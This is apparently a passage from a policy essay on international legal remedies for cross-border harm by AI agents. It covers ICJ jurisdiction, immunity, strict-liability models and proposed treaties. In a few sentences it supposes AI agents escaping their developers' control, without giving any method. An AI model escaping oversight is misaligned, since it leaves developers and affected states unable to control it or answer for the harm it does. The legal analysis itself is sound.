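Kenya would need an American company's records to prove that the United States had been careless. The International Court of Justice can ask a government for documents and formally note a refusal, but it can't search anyone's files. In *Corfu Channel*, it asked Britain for certain naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not treat the refusal as evidence against it. A government protecting its companies' trade secrets could expect similar leniency.

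A treaty could deal with this by presuming against whoever withholds the logs. Similarly, under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce.

Causation is harder to prove when the breach is a failure to act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It ordered no compensation because it couldn't conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been prevented if Serbia had met that duty. If an AI agent did $20 million of damage to a hospital, and a test that the state failed to require would have had a 40 per cent chance of revealing the fault, the hospital would probably get nothing under the court's reasoning.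 Under a rule that compensated for lost chances, it would get $8 million, but international law has no such general rule. Victims may therefore get the least compensation for missing tests and late warnings, even if these are the easiest breaches to prove.

The court can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, during Nicaragua's case about the contras, and China's present government has never given it. Kenya would need a treaty that sends the dispute to the court, or a special agreement like the one between Canada and the United States over the smelter. The UN General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, but the court can't award damages that way.

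A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice may still not be paid. In December 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the damage and deaths in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused, and Britain received $2 million in 1996 as part of a settlement that also returned gold to Albania. The Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but the United States and China can each veto enforcement, and in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment.

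### What the patients themselves can do

Kenya could claim on behalf of the injured patients and their relatives, but it could decide not to, for example to protect its relations with the United States. If the patients wanted to bring their own case outside the human rights bodies, they could consider three defendants and courts.

A suit against the US government in a Kenyan court would face the rule of state immunity, which generally prevents one country's courts from judging another country's acts of government. Many countries make an exception for injuries on their own soil, but courts disagree about whether it covers acts committed from abroad. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia, which had allegedly infected a man's computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the wrong took place abroad. In 2022 the High Court in London refused Saudi Arabia immunity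 over spyware on the phones of a satirist living in Britain. Both cases concerned deliberate spying. An official's failure to make a company test its model is further removed from the injury and more clearly an act of government.

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the US government in American courts over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the negligence occurred in the United States. The exclusion would almost certainly defeat the Kenyan patients' claim.

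A private developer has no immunity, so suing the company is the patients' best option. But an American judge may decide that the case belongs in Kenya, as a New York judge did in 1986 when he sent the Bhopal gas leak claims to India. India had sought more than $3 billion and settled with Union Carbide, the American parent company, for $470 million. If the patients won in Kenya and the developer had no property there, they would have to ask American courts to enforce the judgment. In either country, they might also have to prove negligence when the company holds most of the evidence.

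### Liability without a breach

Some older rules avoid many of these problems by requiring compensation whether or not anyone was careless. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators partly adopted this approach by providing for compensation if the fumes did more damage despite full compliance with the new controls.

| | Nuclear liability conventions | Space Liability Convention (1972) | ILC principles on allocating loss (2006) |
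|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The plant's operator | The launching state | Normally the operator |
| Does the victim have to prove fault? | No | Not for damage on the ground | No |
| Limit on liability | Usually | None | Left to each state |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Not required | Recommended |
| Where to claim | Normally the courts of the country where the accident happened | Between governments, then a claims commission | National courts, on equal terms with local victims |
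| Legal force | Binds parties | Binds parties | Not binding |

The nuclear treaties give victims one defendant and several layers of compensation. Tran describes the layers under the Paris Convention and the agreement that supplements it: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's state and €300 million from the member states together. The first two layers would cover an accident that did €1 billion of damage, but all three would cover only 30 per cent of €5 billion. Compensation for Fukushima has exceeded 10 trillion yen, many times the total of the three layers.

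Tran thinks the main difficulty for AI, perhaps an insoluble one, is choosing whom to hold liable. A nuclear accident starts at one large plant, but an AI accident may involve a developer, a start-up that adapted the model, a cloud company and a customer. A small firm in a poor country couldn't pay for a large accident. The problem is less serious when a frontier developer runs the agent itself, as in the Medicare breach. For models that others adapt, the developer could pay first and recover the money from whoever caused the harm. Nuclear law generally restricts such recovery, but an AI treaty needn't. Somebody who runs a copy of an open-weight model anonymously will probably never pay, so victims would need a common fund.

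If taxpayers guarantee a compensation fund, companies could keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and developers could become less careful. Tran finds little scholarly support for schemes that governments underwrite entirely, except where governments are deeply involved in the activity or benefit directly from it. This suggests that a state should pay in full for accidents in its national AI programme, while private developers should carry insurance, with public money only as a reserve.

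Such a fund could reach people in countries with weak courts by following the example of international vaccine compensation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a scheme run with the World Health Organization paid for serious vaccine injuries in poorer countries without requiring proof of negligence. A small charge on each dose funded it, and Tran points out that it also covered conflict zones. A similar charge on the use of frontier models could fund payments to the Kenyan patients. But vaccine injuries usually happen one at a time, whereas a single faulty model could damage thousands of hospitals on the same day and empty the fund.

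The nuclear treaties would also need changing before they suited affected states. Until the late 1980s the two main nuclear conventions operated separately, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not create liability towards victims in a country belonging to the other. Under the nuclear rules, if an AI accident counted as happening where the developer runs its servers, the Kenyan patients would have to claim in California, so a treaty for AI should let them claim at home. It should also set out who pays after an attack. Article 9 of the Paris Convention exempts operators from liability for damage directly caused by armed conflict or civil war, although Tran says there is no exemption for armed conflict. Terrorism is not in itself grounds for exemption, and a comparable rule for AI would keep developers liable when criminals steal a model that they failed to protect.

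The Space Liability Convention would be a more generous model for affected states, because it makes a government pay for damage even when a private company launched from its territory. Canada relied on it in the Cosmos 954 claim. An AI treaty based on it would make the United States pay whenever an American company's agent disabled a hospital abroad, and give the government a strong reason to make developers test their systems and carry insurance. But governments accepted this rule when they carried out nearly all launches themselves and falling satellites were rare. The United States seems very unlikely to accept it for every private AI company.

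### Walton's proposal for cyber operations

Walton argues in *Duties Owed*, a 2017 Yale Law Journal article, that states already have liability of this kind under customary law. Her subject is state-sponsored cyber attacks too small to count as force or unlawful intervention. The United States blamed North Korea for such an attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. The attack destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers, but it was hard to say which rule North Korea had broken. Walton proposes that liability should arise from the harm itself, if the harm is severe enough and the attack caused it. Neither the harm nor the causal link would have to be physical.

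Her approach has advantages for AI. Nobody would have to show that an escaped agent's developer was careless or that copying files violates sovereignty. Governments may also be more willing to pay for damage than to admit that they broke the law. In 1955 the United States gave Japan $2 million after fallout from a nuclear test hit a fishing boat, and expressly left aside the question of legal liability.

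The argument is much weaker as a statement of existing law. States agreed to automatic liability for satellites in a treaty, and the Soviet Union admitted no liability when it paid Canada. When the International Law Commission returned to the subject in 2006, it made the operator liable first and used the word "should" throughout. Walton is also writing about state-sponsored attacks. Making a government pay for an accident at a private company that it had supervised reasonably goes much further. Her proposal would be a sensible treaty rule for agents that governments run themselves.

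### Whether liability encourages concealment

If companies and governments have to pay for every accident they report, they may report fewer of them. Suppose an accident would cost a company $10 million in compensation and a $20 million fine, and there is a 25 per cent chance that someone discovers it if the company doesn't report it. Reporting costs the company $30 million, while not reporting costs $7.5 million on average (0.25 × 30), so a company that cares only about money won't report the accident.

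A safe harbour that waives the fine for prompt reports reduces the cost of reporting to $10 million, which is still more than the $7.5 million average cost of silence. If the state also doubles the fine for hidden accidents, silence costs $12.5 million on average (0.25 × 50), and reporting becomes cheaper. Better monitoring has a similar effect. With the original fine and a 40 per cent chance of discovery, silence costs $12 million on average. The leniency that Australia and the White House have considered would therefore encourage much more reporting if independent researchers and foreign hospitals could find incidents for themselves.

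Liability without fault may even make reports more candid, because if a company has to pay anyway, an engineer's honest account of what went wrong is much less likely to hurt it. Aviation already combines such liability with blame-free investigations. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes airlines liable, without proof of fault, for up to about $200,000 per passenger killed or injured in an accident.

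An AI treaty could also limit a developer's liability only if the developer reports accidents. The developer would keep the limit if it warned the victim within, say, 24 hours of discovering an accident, and lose it if it hid the accident. Maritime law similarly usually lets shipowners limit what they pay unless they caused the loss recklessly. The treaty could provide that a government doesn't admit a breach by making a voluntary payment, just as it doesn't by giving a warning.

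### Proposals for binding rules

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early December 2026 there was no such agreement, but there were several proposals:

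| Proposal | Testing | Incident notification | Information sharing | States without frontier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI framework convention (2024) | Left to protocols | Left to protocols | Left largely to protocols | Sharing AI's benefits is a main aim |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Audits and inspections of the most capable systems | Depends on the agency's powers | Could pass findings to members | Depends on their votes and access |
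| September call (2026) | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Shared reports of serious incidents | Common standards | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
| Guterres's framework (2026) | Independent evaluation by common methods | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | A shared understanding of risks | A say for every country |
| EU ministers' pact (2026) | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |

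The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed its convention as a first step. Governments would agree on aims and institutions, then add detailed duties in protocols that smaller groups could join. This approach worked for the ozone layer, where binding limits followed the framework treaty after about two and a half years. It worked less well for the climate, where emissions kept rising for decades after states signed a framework in 1992. A framework for AI would have the same weakness if it postponed testing and notification, the duties that affected states need most.

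The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and test whether they met safety standards. The IAEA can inspect the safety of a power station only when invited, but it has binding powers to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Those checks fall mainly on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency would instead need to inspect the few countries with frontier developers, which are also the most powerful ones.

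The leaders who signed the September call want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland doesn't mention compensation. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. Britain's absence may not mean opposition, since Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

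France later led the Paris call, which six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and independently evaluated compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, although the United States did not. Their participation could give people abroad some protection in the meantime, but a company can withdraw a promise far more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

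At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, reports The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to companies too, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not say that the framework had to be a treaty, and a non-binding one would leave injured states with the remedies they have now.

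A year is short but not absurd, given that governments adopted the two nuclear conventions five months after Chernobyl. But governments have done much less preparation for AI. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records that the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance took place only in July 2026. AI also has no equivalent of the 1984 nuclear guidelines that both superpowers had helped to write.

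On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global agreement after new warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Charter97, a Belarusian news site, relayed their interviews with Politico. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wants the EU to take a common position and start the process. His government had already suggested in October that independent experts should assess frontier laboratories. France wants Europe to play a larger part in writing international rules. Estonia's minister mentioned propaganda and autonomous weapons, and including them would make the treaty much wider. Poland's minister stressed that laws are not enough without investment in cyber defence.

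Amodei proposed more specific measures that day, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model to check its safety. Foreign governments could use the pause to study the test results and ask for changes if the treaty also gave them notice. Without notice, the pause would protect them only against dangers that testers in the developer's country thought of.

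The main obstacles to a treaty are the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, reports The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, so it does not oppose international institutions in principle, but it may resist inspections of its laboratories.

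Countries could start an AI treaty without waiting for every state that develops frontier AI, and make joining worthwhile for the rest. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave producers a reason to want their governments to join. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise bar public services and large companies from buying frontier models that had not passed agreed tests, wherever the developer was based. This would work best on companies that want to sell in Europe. It would do little about open-weight models, which people can download for free, or about an agent that escapes before its developer has anything to sell.

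The Montreal Protocol's members also set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Countries without frontier programmes would need a similar fund, because a right to examine test results is of little use to a ministry without staff who can interpret them. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of specialised AI processors, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Kenyan testers could use such a pool if the treaty also obliged the developer's home state to give them access to the model.
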